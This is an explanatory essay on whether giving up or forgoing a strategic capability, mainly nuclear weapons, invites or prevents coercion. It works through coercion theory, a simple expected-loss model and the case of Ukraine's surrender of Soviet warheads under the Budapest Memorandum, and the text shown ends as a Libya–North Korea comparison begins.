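# Whether Giving Up a Strategic Capability Makes Coercion More or Less Likely

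## The two opposed arguments and the terms they use

States sometimes give up a powerful weapon or decide not to build one they could build. Scholars of international security disagree about how this affects a state's safety. Some argue that the state loses its protection and that stronger rivals will then make demands it cannot refuse. Others argue that the weapon, or the effort to get it, had provoked the threats against the state. Most of the evidence concerns nuclear weapons, but the dispute has extended to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), especially since September 2026, when leading AI executives called for slower development.

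China faced both dangers within about ten years. In 1955, when it had no nuclear weapons, President Eisenhower warned it not to invade Taiwan by remarking that such weapons could be used like a bullet, as the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann recounts in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*. By the early 1960s China was building a bomb, and President Kennedy considered attacking its nuclear plants. The options included tactical nuclear weapons and saboteurs from Taiwan, as Fuhrmann describes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. American officials decided against an attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. In Syria's case, Israel bombed the reactor at al Kibar in 2007, before it had started up. The dispute is over whether a state is in more danger of being threatened because it lacks the weapon or of being bombed while building it, and for which states.

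### Coercion, deterrence and compellence

Coercion means getting another actor to do something, or not do it, by threatening harm. The economist Thomas Schelling, who gave the field much of its vocabulary in *Arms and Influence* (1966), wrote in its opening chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, that "the power to hurt is bargaining power." He distinguished coercion from brute force, which a state uses to take what it wants or destroy what it fears, regardless of the victim's wishes. Coercion works through the victim's choice, so the victim must be able to avoid the pain by giving way.

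By that standard, a preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival from acquiring a capability it does not yet have, is usually brute force. Israel's raid on Syria came without warning and destroyed the reactor. Those who want the weapon therefore tend to focus on the risk of blackmail, while those who warn against it focus mostly on the risk of being attacked. A fair comparison has to measure both harms on the same scale.

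Coercion takes two forms. Deterrence aims to stop an actor from doing something it has not yet done, while compellence aims to make an actor change what it is doing or give something up. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* explains the difference with two cars. A driver who parks across the road deters an oncoming driver, who can see the obstacle and must decide whether to hit it. A driver who wants a parked car out of the way has a harder job, and must approach so fast that only the other driver can still prevent the crash. Someone who deters can wait indefinitely, but someone who compels needs a deadline and has to make clear how much is enough, since an order to go back doesn't specify how far.

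An order to disarm is compellence, while a weapon that its owner keeps to be left alone is a deterrent. By Schelling's reasoning, the owner of an arsenal therefore has an easier task than a rival who wants to frighten it into giving the arsenal up.

### Four ways of forgoing a capability

Forgoing is the general word for giving a capability up or going without it, and it covers four quite different acts.

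A state can give up a working weapon. Fuhrmann notes that only South Africa has fully dismantled nuclear bombs it built itself; Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine returned the warheads on their soil to Moscow after the Soviet Union fell apart. A state can also abandon a programme before it produces a weapon, as Libya did after a bargain with the United States and Britain in 2003. Another option is never to start a programme, which is what most states have done. Or a state can slow down. In AI this is called pacing, which means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than one could, without halting it.

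A state that surrenders a capability loses protection it already has. A state that abandons a programme, slows it or never begins gives up only the prospect of protection, and may also remove a rival's reason to attack. How much either state gives up depends on its recovery time, the time it would need to get the capability or get it back. Some states without nuclear weapons have a great deal of latent capability, meaning they have the means to build a weapon fairly quickly. In 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Japan could obtain at least a crude device within a year.

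Governments have even tried to use a short recovery time as a deterrent in place of a weapon. In March 1977 General Ivan Kukoč, a senior Yugoslav commander, announced that Yugoslavia would arm itself with nuclear weapons if attacked, and that other countries could prevent this by keeping the peace. Scholars disagree about whether such warnings deter anyone. Fuhrmann argues that they sometimes do, but that the prospect of a bomb can also provoke the attack it was meant to deter.

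### The argument that the capability protects

The case for getting or keeping the capability rests on five premises.

1. Rivals would coerce the state if they could do so safely.
2. The capability lets its owner do them unacceptable harm.
3. Rivals believe that the owner would carry out the threat.
4. Nothing else available to the state protects it as well.
5. The state survives the period in which it is acquiring the capability.

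The argument needs all five, and some are less secure than others. One concerns the rivals' intentions. *Fear Factor* (Glaser 2024) distinguishes greedy states from insecure ones. The standard advice is to deter a greedy rival. An insecure rival is harder to deal with, because measures that one side takes for its own defence look to the other like preparations for attack, a problem scholars call the security dilemma. If the rival is mainly frightened, a new weapon may create the hostility it was meant to guard against.

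Nuclear weapons can clearly do unacceptable harm. Fuhrmann cites an estimate that a Hiroshima-type bomb, small by today's standards, would kill about 83,800 people if it exploded over Houston. A state does not have to be the stronger side to threaten such harm. Opposing armies partly cancel each other out, but as Schelling pointed out, one side's suffering does not reduce the other's. A small state that cannot win a war can therefore still make victory unbearable for its enemy, which is much of the reason nuclear weapons appeal to weak states.

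The argument is weaker where it depends on rivals believing the threat. Rivals know that a nuclear strike would be ruinous for the state that launched it, and suicidal against another nuclear power. States have attacked opponents that had nuclear weapons: Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, and Pakistan started the Kargil War with India in 1999. Kennedy remarked in 1961 that he would need a bigger reason than access to Berlin before threatening the Soviet Union with nuclear war. Nuclear weapons therefore protect their owner best when its survival is at stake, and less as the demand gets smaller.

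The last two premises are in tension, and Monteiro and Debs built a theory on this in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*. They argue that a state wants the bomb when it faces a grave threat and no ally offers reliable protection, but gets the chance to build one only if it is powerful compared with its adversaries or has a powerful ally to protect it in the meantime. A weak state therefore lacks the opportunity if it has no such ally, and lacks the motive if its ally protects it fully. Only powerful states, and weak ones whose allies leave some important security goal uncovered, can have both. In *Nuclear Politics*, Debs and Monteiro argue that the opportunity depends on whether conventional forces or an ally can deter a preventive attack before the bomb is ready. If they are right, many of the states for which the protective argument sounds most persuasive could never have acted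 on it.

### The argument that pursuing it invites harm

The opposing argument starts from the same period of acquisition. Rivals can often see a programme before it yields a weapon. They expect to be in a worse position once it does, and they can act while it is still fairly safe to do so. Another premise is that they would have left the state alone, or at least for longer, if it had not begun. The final premise is that restraint brings an ally, trade, relief from sanctions, or a rival who no longer feels the need to arm.

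Historical cases support the first part. Fuhrmann counts eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which states seriously considered preventive attacks on an adversary's nuclear plants. In the 1980s, India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, then called it off at the last minute. Fear of the consequences does not reliably hold attackers back. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps tested whether it does on cases from 1941 to 2000 and found that states will accept substantial consequences if they think a particular country's bomb would gravely threaten them.

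States can also respond to a rival's nuclear programme with sanctions, which are milder than bombing. In *The Art of Coercion*, Reid Pauly (2025) counts at least twenty-one occasions on which states threatened sanctions or force over another's nuclear programme. Building a weapon can also start an arms race. Egypt's president Nasser declared in 1961 that Egypt would get atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them, so an Israeli bomb carried the risk of an Egyptian one. A rival that expects to lose bargaining power may also start a fight over an unrelated dispute, such as a border, because it would rather settle the matter now than later.

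Fuhrmann acknowledges that actual attacks are rare. In his survey, which runs to about 2012, all the strikes on states without nuclear weapons hit countries that were not democracies. The strikes also tended to occur between enemies. Israel had fought Iraq in two wars before it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but it did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants, partly because the two countries had no history of major war. This complicates the case for restraint, because if a long quarrel leads both to the programme and to the attack on it, giving up the programme removes the target but does not end the quarrel.

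Building a nuclear weapon reduces the danger of attack but does not quite end it. The theorist Kenneth Waltz found preventive strikes on nuclear-armed states hard to imagine, but some American officials called for them against the Soviet Union in the 1950s. The Soviet Union considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities in 1969, five years after China's first test.

The promises states receive in return for restraint vary a good deal in value. A security guarantee is a promise to defend a state, and it can replace a weapon, at least if the guarantor is willing to fight. A security assurance is only a political promise not to attack or threaten the state, so its value depends on whether the promiser keeps its word. Ukraine received assurances when it gave up the warheads on its territory.

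### The assurance dilemma

Schelling held that every coercive threat needs an assurance that the target will be spared if it complies. A warning to stop or be shot, for example, works only if the person believes that stopping will save him. This need for assurance is central to Pauly's explanation of why threats fail so often, even when strong states make them. By one count, stronger coercers have got what they demanded only 36 percent of the time. Pauly calls the problem the assurance dilemma. Greater power makes a threat easier to believe, but it also makes the assurance harder to give, because there is less to stop the threatener from hurting the target after it has complied.

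A state may punish a target that has given in because its negotiations were only a cover. Japan kept its diplomats talking in Washington in 1941 after it had decided on war. The threatener may also want to impress an audience. In 1975 Henry Kissinger pressed for air strikes on Cambodia as a lesson to others, even after securing the release of the crew of an American ship, the *Mayaguez*. Pauly thinks that even threateners who sincerely intend to spare a target that complies have trouble doing so. If the same sanctions punish a nuclear programme and human rights abuses, giving up the programme brings no relief. Allies and legislatures may insist on punishment whatever the negotiators have agreed. And a state that admits to a secret programme also admits that it lied, which can lead to new demands.

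Pauly's remedies follow from these causes. The threatener can attach each punishment to a single demand, keep potential spoilers out of the bargain, and show the target how much it already knows, so that a confession reveals nothing new. By his count, however, US National Security Strategy documents since 1987 contain on average thirteen times as many threats as assurances.

When Czechoslovakia gave up the Sudetenland in 1938, it also gave up its border fortifications. Pauly treats this as a separate difficulty, the older "commitment problem", in which a concession shifts the balance of power and so invites new demands. A state that surrenders a weapon faces both difficulties, because it has to believe that the threatener intends to spare it now and it gives up the means to punish the threatener for changing its mind later. This is the strongest support for the protective argument. Pauly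 does not think it settles the matter, because assurances need not be perfect. Every concession is partly a bet, and targets accept worse bets to avoid worse punishments.

The dilemma also applies to a state that is still building nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann argues that a state with finished weapons has little trouble with assurance, because nobody expects an unprovoked nuclear strike in peacetime. A state with a half-built weapon has to persuade its rivals that it will stop if they leave it alone. They may conclude that it will get the bomb whatever they do, which gives them a strong reason to strike early. The think tank Defense Priorities (2025) compares this to a man at gunpoint who grabs for the gun because he thinks he will be shot regardless.

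### An illustrative model

A small model with invented probabilities illustrates how the two arguments trade off. Nobody has measured these probabilities for a real state.

Suppose a state looks ahead N years, and the capability would take T years to build. In each year of building, the probability that a rival attacks to prevent it is a, and an attack causes a loss of A. The yearly probability that someone successfully coerces the state is r without the capability and falls to k with it. Each successful act of coercion causes a loss of L.

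A state that never builds can expect to lose N × r × L. A state that builds stays open to coercion for T years, runs the risk of attack in those same years, and then enjoys the lower rate for the rest of the period. Its expected loss is T × r × L + T × a × A + (N − T) × k × L. Setting the two against each other, the years of coercion during building cancel out, and building lowers the expected loss only if

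T × a × A < (N − T) × (r − k) × L.

On the left is the cost of getting through the building period. On the right is the coercion avoided afterwards.

Suppose the horizon is 30 years, building takes five, an attack and an act of coercion do equal damage (A = L = 1), r is 3 percent and k is 1 percent. The right side is then 25 × 0.02, or 0.5. The left side is also 0.5 when a, the annual chance of attack, is 10 percent, so building and restraint have the same expected loss, 0.9. If a is only 2 percent, building is better, with an expected loss of 0.5 against 0.9. If a is 10 percent but an ally's support cuts r to 2 percent, restraint is better, with an expected loss of 0.6 against 0.85. If the ally would withdraw its support from a state that built, the expected loss from building rises to 0.9, because r would be 3 percent while it builds.

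The answer depends heavily on how long building takes. The table gives the yearly chance of attack at which building and restraint are equally good, and above that chance restraint is better.

| Building time (T) | Break-even chance of attack, no ally (r = 3%) | Break-even chance of attack, with an ally (r = 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 58% | 29% |
| 5 years | 10% | 5% |
| 10 years | 4% | 2% |
| 15 years | 2% | 1% |

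Five years is optimistic for most countries. Fuhrmann reports that states have taken about ten years on average to produce significant quantities of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the hardest step in making a bomb. Of eighteen countries that tried to enrich uranium with centrifuges, only seven succeeded, and those seven needed fifteen years on average to get a large plant. The model assumes that a country that tries to build a bomb will succeed. If the chance of success is instead seven in eighteen, the fifteen-year break-even without an ally drops from 2 percent to about 0.8 percent.

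Slowing down looks risky on these numbers. A state that stretches its programme from five years to ten doubles the time in which a rival can attack, so it must cut the yearly chance of attack from 10 percent to 4 to keep the overall risk from rising. In the model, slowing down helps only if rivals notice it and are reassured.

The model makes three questionable simplifications. It treats r and a as separate, but the rival most likely to blackmail a state is often the one most likely to bomb it, so a stronger threat raises both sides of the inequality. It leaves out the possibility that an attack destroys the programme, which would make building look worse. It also treats A and L as equal, which they rarely are, since an attack can range from a raid on one reactor that does little damage to an invasion that brings down the government.

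A state with a working arsenal has already finished building, so T is zero and the left side vanishes. Keeping the weapon is then better than giving it up if it lowers the chance of coercion at all. Over 30 years, the state that keeps it expects to lose 0.3 and the state that surrenders it expects to lose 0.9. Something has to offset that difference of 0.6 for surrender to make sense. The state might gain an ally who reduces its exposure as much as the weapon did, or trade and aid of equal value, or the arsenal might turn out never to have protected it much. If the state later regrets surrendering the weapon, it has to rebuild and face all the risks of building again. This is why evidence about abandoned programmes is of little use for judging surrendered arsenals, and why South Africa, the only country to have dismantled bombs it made itself, gets so much attention.

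### Five questions for every case

The model's quantities are hard to observe, but historical cases do offer evidence on the conditions behind them. Five questions draw it out.

1. Did the actor control a usable capability? Warheads on a state's territory protect it only if it could fire them, or if rivals think it could. A state without that control gives up much less than the count of warheads suggests.

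2. How strong was the threat? This means the rival's aims as well as its forces. A history of war between the two raises the danger for a state that goes without the weapon, and also for a state that is building one.

3. What substitute protection existed? An ally, other weapons or great wealth can shield an actor that has forgone a capability. It matters whether that shield was already there or came as payment for restraint, since a payment can stop.

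4. Was the restraint mutual and verified? In 1984 the writer Jonathan Schell proposed that all the nuclear powers dismantle their warheads together and keep the ability to rebuild them, so that each would still be afraid to attack. Waltz objected that they would race to rearm in the first crisis, for fear that someone else would get there first. Verification answers part of this objection, because it gives warning. A state that stops alone, or cannot check on its rival, does not have even that.

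5. How long was the recovery time? If it is short and rivals know about it, the actor has given up less, and they may still hesitate. Belgium ran a plant for separating plutonium from 1966 to 1974, and in those years foreign governments took the possibility of a Belgian bomb seriously. By the early 1980s it could probably still have built one quickly, but Fuhrmann finds no sign that anyone was thinking about it. A short recovery time can also be too long. Germany and the Soviet Union overran Poland in 1939 in little more than a month, and probably no state without nuclear weapons today could build one in that time.

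## Ukraine: warheads returned for security assurances

When Ukraine became independent in 1991, it had more nuclear warheads on its territory than Britain, France and China combined. By mid-1996 it had sent them all to Russia. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Many people have concluded that Ukraine gave away the one thing that would have kept it safe. That conclusion assumes Ukraine could have fired the warheads, or could have gained the ability to do so before Russia stopped it.

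### What Ukraine inherited

In *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (2022), Mariana Budjeryn reconstructed the episode from archives and interviews in the former Soviet Union and the United States. Her figures for the long-range weapons in the three non-Russian republics that inherited them are below.

| | Ukraine | Kazakhstan | Belarus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles | 176 | 104 | 81 |
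| Warheads on those missiles | 1,240 | 1,040 | 81 |
| Long-range bombers | 44 | 40 | none |
| Nuclear cruise missiles for the bombers | about 600 | 370 | none |

Counts of the bombers' weapons vary. The Arms Control Association's *Ukraine, Nuclear Weapons, and Security Assurances at a Glance* puts Ukraine's total at about 1,900 strategic warheads. There were also some 2,600 tactical weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. Of the missiles, 130 were SS-19s with six warheads each and 46 were newer SS-24s with ten each. A factory in the Ukrainian city of Dnipropetrovsk had built the SS-24s.

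### Who could launch them

Only Moscow could launch the nuclear missiles in Ukraine. The Soviet Union had built its missile forces as one system, with underground cables running to Moscow, and nobody could simply divide it along the new borders. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, alone had the briefcase and the code to unlock a launch.

Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, had some power to block Moscow's orders to the missile army in Ukraine. He shared a spoken code with the general who commanded it, and the general was not supposed to carry out an order from Moscow without that code. This veto depended on the general's loyalty. Kravchuk also wanted a technical "blocking button", but the head of the Ukrainian firm that designed missile guidance systems told him in April 1992 that nobody could install one without Russia's consent.

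Budjeryn wrote in *Inheriting the Bomb* that Moscow had physical control of the central warhead stores. Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who took part in the negotiations, disputed this in *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025). Retired Russian officers had told him that only Ukrainian personnel guarded the warheads, and Budjeryn accepted the correction. In the same exchange, the Ukrainian scholar Polina Sinovets suggested that some of the tactical weapons in Ukraine may have lacked electronic locks, because according to a Russian general, Russia did not finish fitting them to its nuclear forces until 1993. However, all the tactical weapons in Ukraine had been moved to Russia by May 1992.

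### What it would have taken to control them

Ukraine could probably have taken over the missiles. Bruce Blair (1993), a specialist in nuclear command systems, thought Ukraine might quickly bypass the Russian locks if it seized the missile forces intact. The main remaining hurdle would be programming targets in Russia. He was less sure about the roughly 670 bomber warheads. Ukraine might already have held them in practice, but he reported a belief that Russia had removed guidance parts from the cruise missiles. Estimates of how long Ukraine needed to gain full operational control ranged from a few months to a year and a half.

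Maintaining the weapons would have been harder. Ukraine relied on Russian specialists to service the warheads, and in 1993 it had to put two regiments' worth of SS-19s into storage because parts of their warheads had passed their service life. The Dnipropetrovsk factory could maintain the SS-24s, but even those would reach the end of their service life in the early 2000s.

Replacing the inherited warheads would have required a weapons industry that Ukraine had only in part. According to *Denuclearization Again?* (Budjeryn and Sinovets, 2018), Ukraine had uranium mines, reactors, a heavy-water plant, two leading physics institutes and perhaps a Soviet warhead design. Spent fuel from one of the Chernobyl reactors was rich in weapons-grade plutonium, but Ukraine had no plant to extract it. It also had no uranium enrichment plant and no warhead factory. Ukrainian scientists estimated in 1993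 that they could be enriching uranium in five to seven years. The economy was shrinking fast and inflation was out of control. Blair judged in 1995 that assembling a makeshift deterrent from the inherited parts would cost relatively little at first, but that estimate did not cover the industry needed to replace them.

Ukraine's position was therefore closer to that of a state partway through building a bomb than to that of one with a finished arsenal.

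### From Lisbon to Budapest

In July 1990, before Ukraine was independent, its parliament, the Rada, declared that the country would not accept, produce or acquire nuclear weapons. One reason was the Chernobyl accident of 1986, which had turned many Ukrainians against anything nuclear. Another was that nuclear forces under Moscow's command would tie Ukraine to Moscow. "By being a nuclear power we could not attain full independence," said Volodymyr Vasylenko, who helped draft the declaration.

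Attitudes hardened once Ukraine and Russia began to quarrel over Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet. Early in 1992 Kravchuk stopped sending tactical weapons to Russia, and resumed only when Yeltsin agreed that Ukraine could verify their destruction. The United States wanted only one Soviet successor state to keep nuclear weapons. Under the Lisbon Protocol of 23 May 1992, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus joined Russia as parties to START, the US-Soviet treaty that cut long-range weapons. In exchange, the three agreed to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as non-nuclear states and to eliminate all nuclear weapons on their soil within seven years.

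The protocol did not settle who owned the warheads in the meantime. Ukraine claimed ownership as an heir to the Soviet Union equal to Russia. To Kravchuk and his diplomats, this mainly meant that Ukraine deserved payment. A group in the Rada led by the environment minister, Yuri Kostenko, wanted to keep some of the weapons until Ukraine had found another way to protect itself. In April 1993, 162 politicians signed a list of thirteen conditions for ratifying START. That November the Rada ratified START but rejected the obligation to join the NPT. By then a Russian-Ukrainian summit had failed, partly because the Russian draft required Ukraine to hand over "all" warheads, while Ukraine wanted to exclude those on the SS-24s.

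The United States then joined the talks, which produced the Trilateral Statement of 14 January 1994. Ukraine agreed to send its strategic warheads to Russia. Russia would pay for their uranium with fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations, and a secret annex extended this payment to the tactical weapons already removed. The United States would fund the fuel through a programme that bought uranium from dismantled Soviet warheads. It would also pay to destroy the missiles, silos and bombers, and this aid eventually came to more than $300 million. Ukraine would receive security assurances once it joined the NPT, and the Rada approved accession on 16 November.

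Kazakhstan and Belarus agreed to give up their weapons sooner and with less argument than Ukraine, the only one of the three giving its weapons to the country it feared most. Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, also asked Washington for a security guarantee and got only the standard assurances. But he had just signed a collective security treaty with Russia, and he wanted the American oil company Chevron to invest $50 billion over forty years. Belarus relied on Russia and needed no persuading.

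### What the Budapest Memorandum promises

On 5 December 1994, in Budapest, the leaders of Russia, the United States and Britain signed a memorandum with Ukraine that contained six commitments.

1. To respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders.
2. Not to threaten or use force against it, except in self-defence or as the UN Charter allows.
3. Not to use economic pressure to subordinate it to their own interests.
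4. To seek immediate action from the UN Security Council if Ukraine suffers aggression, or a threat of it, "in which nuclear weapons are used".
5. Not to use nuclear weapons against it, unless it attacks them or their allies alongside a nuclear-armed state.
6. To consult if a question arises about these commitments.

The memorandum is an assurance rather than a guarantee because no signatory promised to fight for Ukraine. The only promise of help, in the fourth commitment, is to seek action from the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, and it covers only aggression involving nuclear weapons. Much of the rest repeats earlier pledges, including those in the UN Charter and the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. The text sets no penalty for violations.

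The United States deliberately used "assurances" rather than the stronger "guarantees" in the English text of the memorandum. The Ukrainian and Russian versions use the word for "guarantees", but US lawyers had put a statement into the negotiating record that the weaker English sense applied to every version. When Ukrainian negotiators asked what would happen if Russia broke its commitments, American officials replied that the United States would act but would not send troops, according to *Budapest Memorandum Myths*, published by CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University.

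Budjeryn shows that Ukraine's leaders knew the promises were weak. They tried to hedge in the law by which Ukraine joined the NPT, which declares that Ukraine would treat force or economic coercion by a nuclear state as "extraordinary circumstances", the treaty's term for grounds to withdraw.

### The debate of 1993

While the talks were going badly, *Foreign Affairs* published two opposing essays. In *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*, John Mearsheimer (1993) argued that Russia was about three times as powerful as Ukraine and that the two were likely to fall out. He argued that only nuclear weapons could protect Ukraine, since no Western country would defend it. In *The Case Against a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*, Steven Miller (1993) rejected the arguments that nuclear weapons would preserve peace and make Ukraine more secure, though he granted that they were serious.

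Mearsheimer made enough specific claims to check.

| Claim in 1993 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Ukraine would keep its nuclear weapons whatever other states did | Wrong. The last ones left in 1996. |
| Relations with Russia would worsen, and Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet were likely causes | Right, though Russia first attacked 21 years later. |
| No state would give Ukraine a meaningful guarantee | Right in 1994, and still right in 2014 and 2022. |
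| Ukraine's army would resist stubbornly but lose | Crimea fell in 2014 almost without a fight. In 2022, however, Russia failed to take Kyiv, and three years later it held about a fifth of the country. |
| Without nuclear weapons, Ukraine would be open to Russian nuclear blackmail | Partly right. Russian threats limited Western help but did not make Ukraine give in. |
| American pressure to disarm would leave Ukraine resentful and mistrustful | Mostly wrong in the 1990s, when the two countries became partners. |
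| Russia would protest against a Ukrainian arsenal but would not go to war over it | Nobody can test this, because Ukraine disarmed. |

He was right about the danger and the West's reluctance, but wrong about what Ukraine would do. He also underrated conventional defence, though Ukraine's has relied heavily on Western weapons and money. Events cannot confirm or refute the last row, which matters most for his recommendation.

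The case against a nuclear Ukraine also depends on what would have happened if Ukraine had kept its warheads. Mearsheimer expected four objections: other countries would copy Ukraine, it could not manage an arsenal safely, Russia would react aggressively, and a nuclear war might follow. The 2022 invasion does not refute these objections, because giving up the warheads could have prevented those harms and still left Ukraine open to invasion.

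### Would Russia have invaded a nuclear Ukraine?

The National Interest's *Deceit, Dread, and Disbelief* (2023) makes the popular claim that two American administrations pressed Ukraine into giving up its only deterrent despite a credible risk of invasion.

A more careful version of the claim is based on what Ukraine already had. Its soldiers guarded the warheads, its engineers had built some of the missiles, and it needed only a few of the weapons to work. Mearsheimer imagined a surprise Russian attack that destroyed every bomber and 90 percent of the missiles. That would leave 18 missiles with 128 warheads, and 13 warheads reaching Russian cities would be enough to devastate Russia. In February 2022 Russian columns drove on Kyiv to bring down the government. If Ukraine had kept its nuclear weapons, President Putin would have had to bet that a government about to fall would not use them.

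Moscow held the launch codes. Ukraine might have changed that in about a year, but Blair warned of a volatile crisis if Ukraine moved to take full control and Russia resisted by force. Russia had already made a similar threat in 1992. When Ukraine suspended transfers of tactical weapons, Russian officials said that weapons left on Ukrainian territory might be destroyed where they were.

Mearsheimer expected Russia to consider a preventive war too, but thought it would hold back because it could never be sure of destroying every warhead. But he warned that American opposition would isolate Ukraine and encourage Russia to attack, so he wanted Washington to help Ukraine become a nuclear power. Washington instead worked with Moscow to disarm it. By his reasoning, a Ukraine that kept its warheads against both countries' wishes would have been in much more danger than one with American support.

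New Kontinent's *Nukes Aren't the Answer for Ukraine* goes further, arguing that no Russian government would have let Ukraine keep nuclear weapons and that war would have come much earlier. An attack was a serious risk, but it was far from certain because Russia was in poor shape. Yeltsin used tanks against his own parliament in 1993, and the Russian army did badly in Chechnya soon afterwards.

Isolation was much more likely. Western governments had made diplomatic recognition conditional on a promise to disarm. Ukraine needed loans from the International Monetary Fund to stop its inflation, and it needed Russian fuel for its power stations. In February 1993 its Foreign Ministry advised the leadership that the benefits of keeping the weapons were doubtful and the consequences abroad would be overwhelmingly bad. Pifer points out that a Ukraine with nuclear weapons would not have had its partnership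 with the United States, its ties with NATO or most of the Western aid it received in the 1990s. Some of these relationships helped it survive in 2022.

Hardly anyone in Kyiv thought of the nuclear weapons as a deterrent. The main exception was General Volodymyr Tolubko, a member of the Rada, who wanted to keep the SS-24s to deter the United States. He admitted that Ukraine could keep them only in close cooperation with Russia. The Foreign Ministry replied that Moscow would agree only in return for a close political and military union. The easiest way to keep the missiles would therefore have required Ukraine to give up the independence they were supposed to protect.

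The age of the weapons also weakens the claim, since those Ukraine had in 1991 would not have lasted until 2014, let alone 2022. By then Ukraine would have needed new warheads and probably new missiles. To make them, it would have had to build the whole industry it lacked during a depression and probably under sanctions. North Korea has shown that a poor and isolated state can do this. But North Korea's government defines itself against the Western order, as Budjeryn and Sinovets note, whereas Ukraine's wanted to join it.

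The argument that keeping nuclear weapons would have protected Ukraine is weakest for Crimea. Russian troops were already there under the agreement on the Black Sea Fleet, so Russia did not have to send an army across the border. Common Dreams (2022) expresses doubt that nuclear weapons would have stopped the annexation, and raises the question of what would have happened if the rebels in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, had captured some. Kyiv would have had to threaten nuclear war over a takeover by soldiers who wore no insignia and had hardly fired a shot, a threat few governments could make believable.

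Kazakhstan and Belarus are roughly comparable cases. They also gave up their warheads and received almost identical memorandums, but both stayed in military alliances with Russia, and Russia has invaded neither. Disarmament alone did not lead to an attack. Ukraine's quarrel with Russia did more than disarmament to cause the war, though disarmament may have made the war easier to start.

An independent Ukrainian arsenal that survived until 2022 would probably have prevented the march on Kyiv, but it would have been much less useful in Crimea. Ukraine seems to have had little chance of building and keeping such an arsenal, since it would have had to get through a dangerous takeover of the weapons, endure years of isolation and replace the weapons completely. By returning the warheads, it gave up the option to try and a good deal of bargaining power.

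### Nuclear weapons in the war itself

The war has also shown limits to the protection that nuclear weapons give their owner. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region and held part of it for months. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with drones it had smuggled in by lorry. One of the bases was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine, and the targets included bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia's published doctrine listed attacks that could undermine its nuclear forces among the grounds for a nuclear response, but Russia answered with conventional missiles and drones.

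Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, yet it invaded and bombed Russia, which has the world's largest stockpile. This makes it harder to argue that Ukrainian nuclear weapons would have stopped every Russian attack. The parallel is not exact, because Ukraine was already fighting for its survival and had less to lose from further escalation, while Russia in 2014 and 2022 was choosing whether to start a war.

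Russia's arsenal did deter the West from joining the fighting. Sinovets, summarising Budjeryn's book, writes that Russian nuclear threats kept other powers out, and that the United States declared at the outset that it would send no troops. President Biden said in 2023 that if Ukraine drove the Russians out completely, Russia would very probably use a nuclear weapon. On this account, the arsenal mattered most because it protected a conventional invasion from outside intervention. Budjeryn thinks that without the arsenal the war would have gone very differently or might never have begun.

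### What the assurances were worth

Even if Ukraine could not have kept a deterrent, the promises it received served it badly. It faced a severe version of the assurance dilemma. Ukraine received the fuel and the dismantling money while the warheads were leaving, but the political promises had to hold for decades after it had nothing left to withhold. Russia, the signatory with the most reason to break those promises, was also the one that had received the weapons.

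The process for enforcing the promises failed the first time Ukraine tried to use it. Ukraine called for consultations in March 2014, as Russian troops were taking over Crimea. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, did not attend the meeting in Paris, although he was in the city, Budjeryn told Connecticut Public (2022). Russia argued that it had made its promises to a different government, although agreements are made between countries, whoever governs them. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions and sent aid, but they did not fight, which is what American officials had told Ukraine to expect.

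Ukraine might not have been able to get firmer guarantees. According to CISAC, Ukrainian officials would almost certainly have demanded them if they had foreseen Russia's invasions in 2014 and 2022, but Washington and London would have refused and the talks would have reached an impasse. Ukraine could perhaps have bargained for things that did not depend on a promise, such as conventional weapons delivered before the last warheads left.

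The broken promises have made similar bargains harder to strike. According to Budjeryn and Sinovets, Ukrainian public support for becoming a nuclear state again rose to almost 50 percent after 2014, compared with an earlier peak of 33 percent in 1994. They expect the next state in Ukraine's position to demand much more in return for disarming. *Should Ukraine Have Kept Nuclear Weapons*, published by the American Foreign Service Association (AFSA), suggests that other states will judge by how the war ends, and that if Ukraine fares badly, countries with large and dangerous neighbours may decide that only nuclear weapons can protect them.

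Ukraine's own hedge proved to be of little use. Russia's annexation of Crimea gave the government the grounds for leaving the NPT that it had written into law twenty years earlier, but it reaffirmed Ukraine's non-nuclear status. Ukraine had no warheads and no enrichment plant, so leaving the treaty would have given it no weapon for years and would have jeopardized the Western support it needed.

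## Libya and North Korea: one gave up its programme, one kept it

Libya agreed to give up its nuclear programme in December 2003. Less than eight years later, Western aircraft bombed its army and rebels killed its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea kept its programme and tested a bomb in 2006, and nobody has attacked it. People often cite the two cases as proof that disarming is fatal. Ukraine had warheads on its soil, but Libya had only some of the machinery for making the explosive material for a bomb, so the comparison depends on whether Libya could have built one with it.

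### What Libya surrendered

On 19 December 2003 Libya's foreign ministry announced that it would eliminate the country's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, give up its longer-range missiles and let inspectors in. The first American flight, in January 2004, took away about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Libya's Disarmament and Relations with the United States*. The US energy secretary estimated that this was 5 percent of the material that would eventually be removed. Five Scud-C missiles followed. According to NTI's *Libya Missile Overview*, Libya had never tested them, and none of its home-built missiles had become operational.

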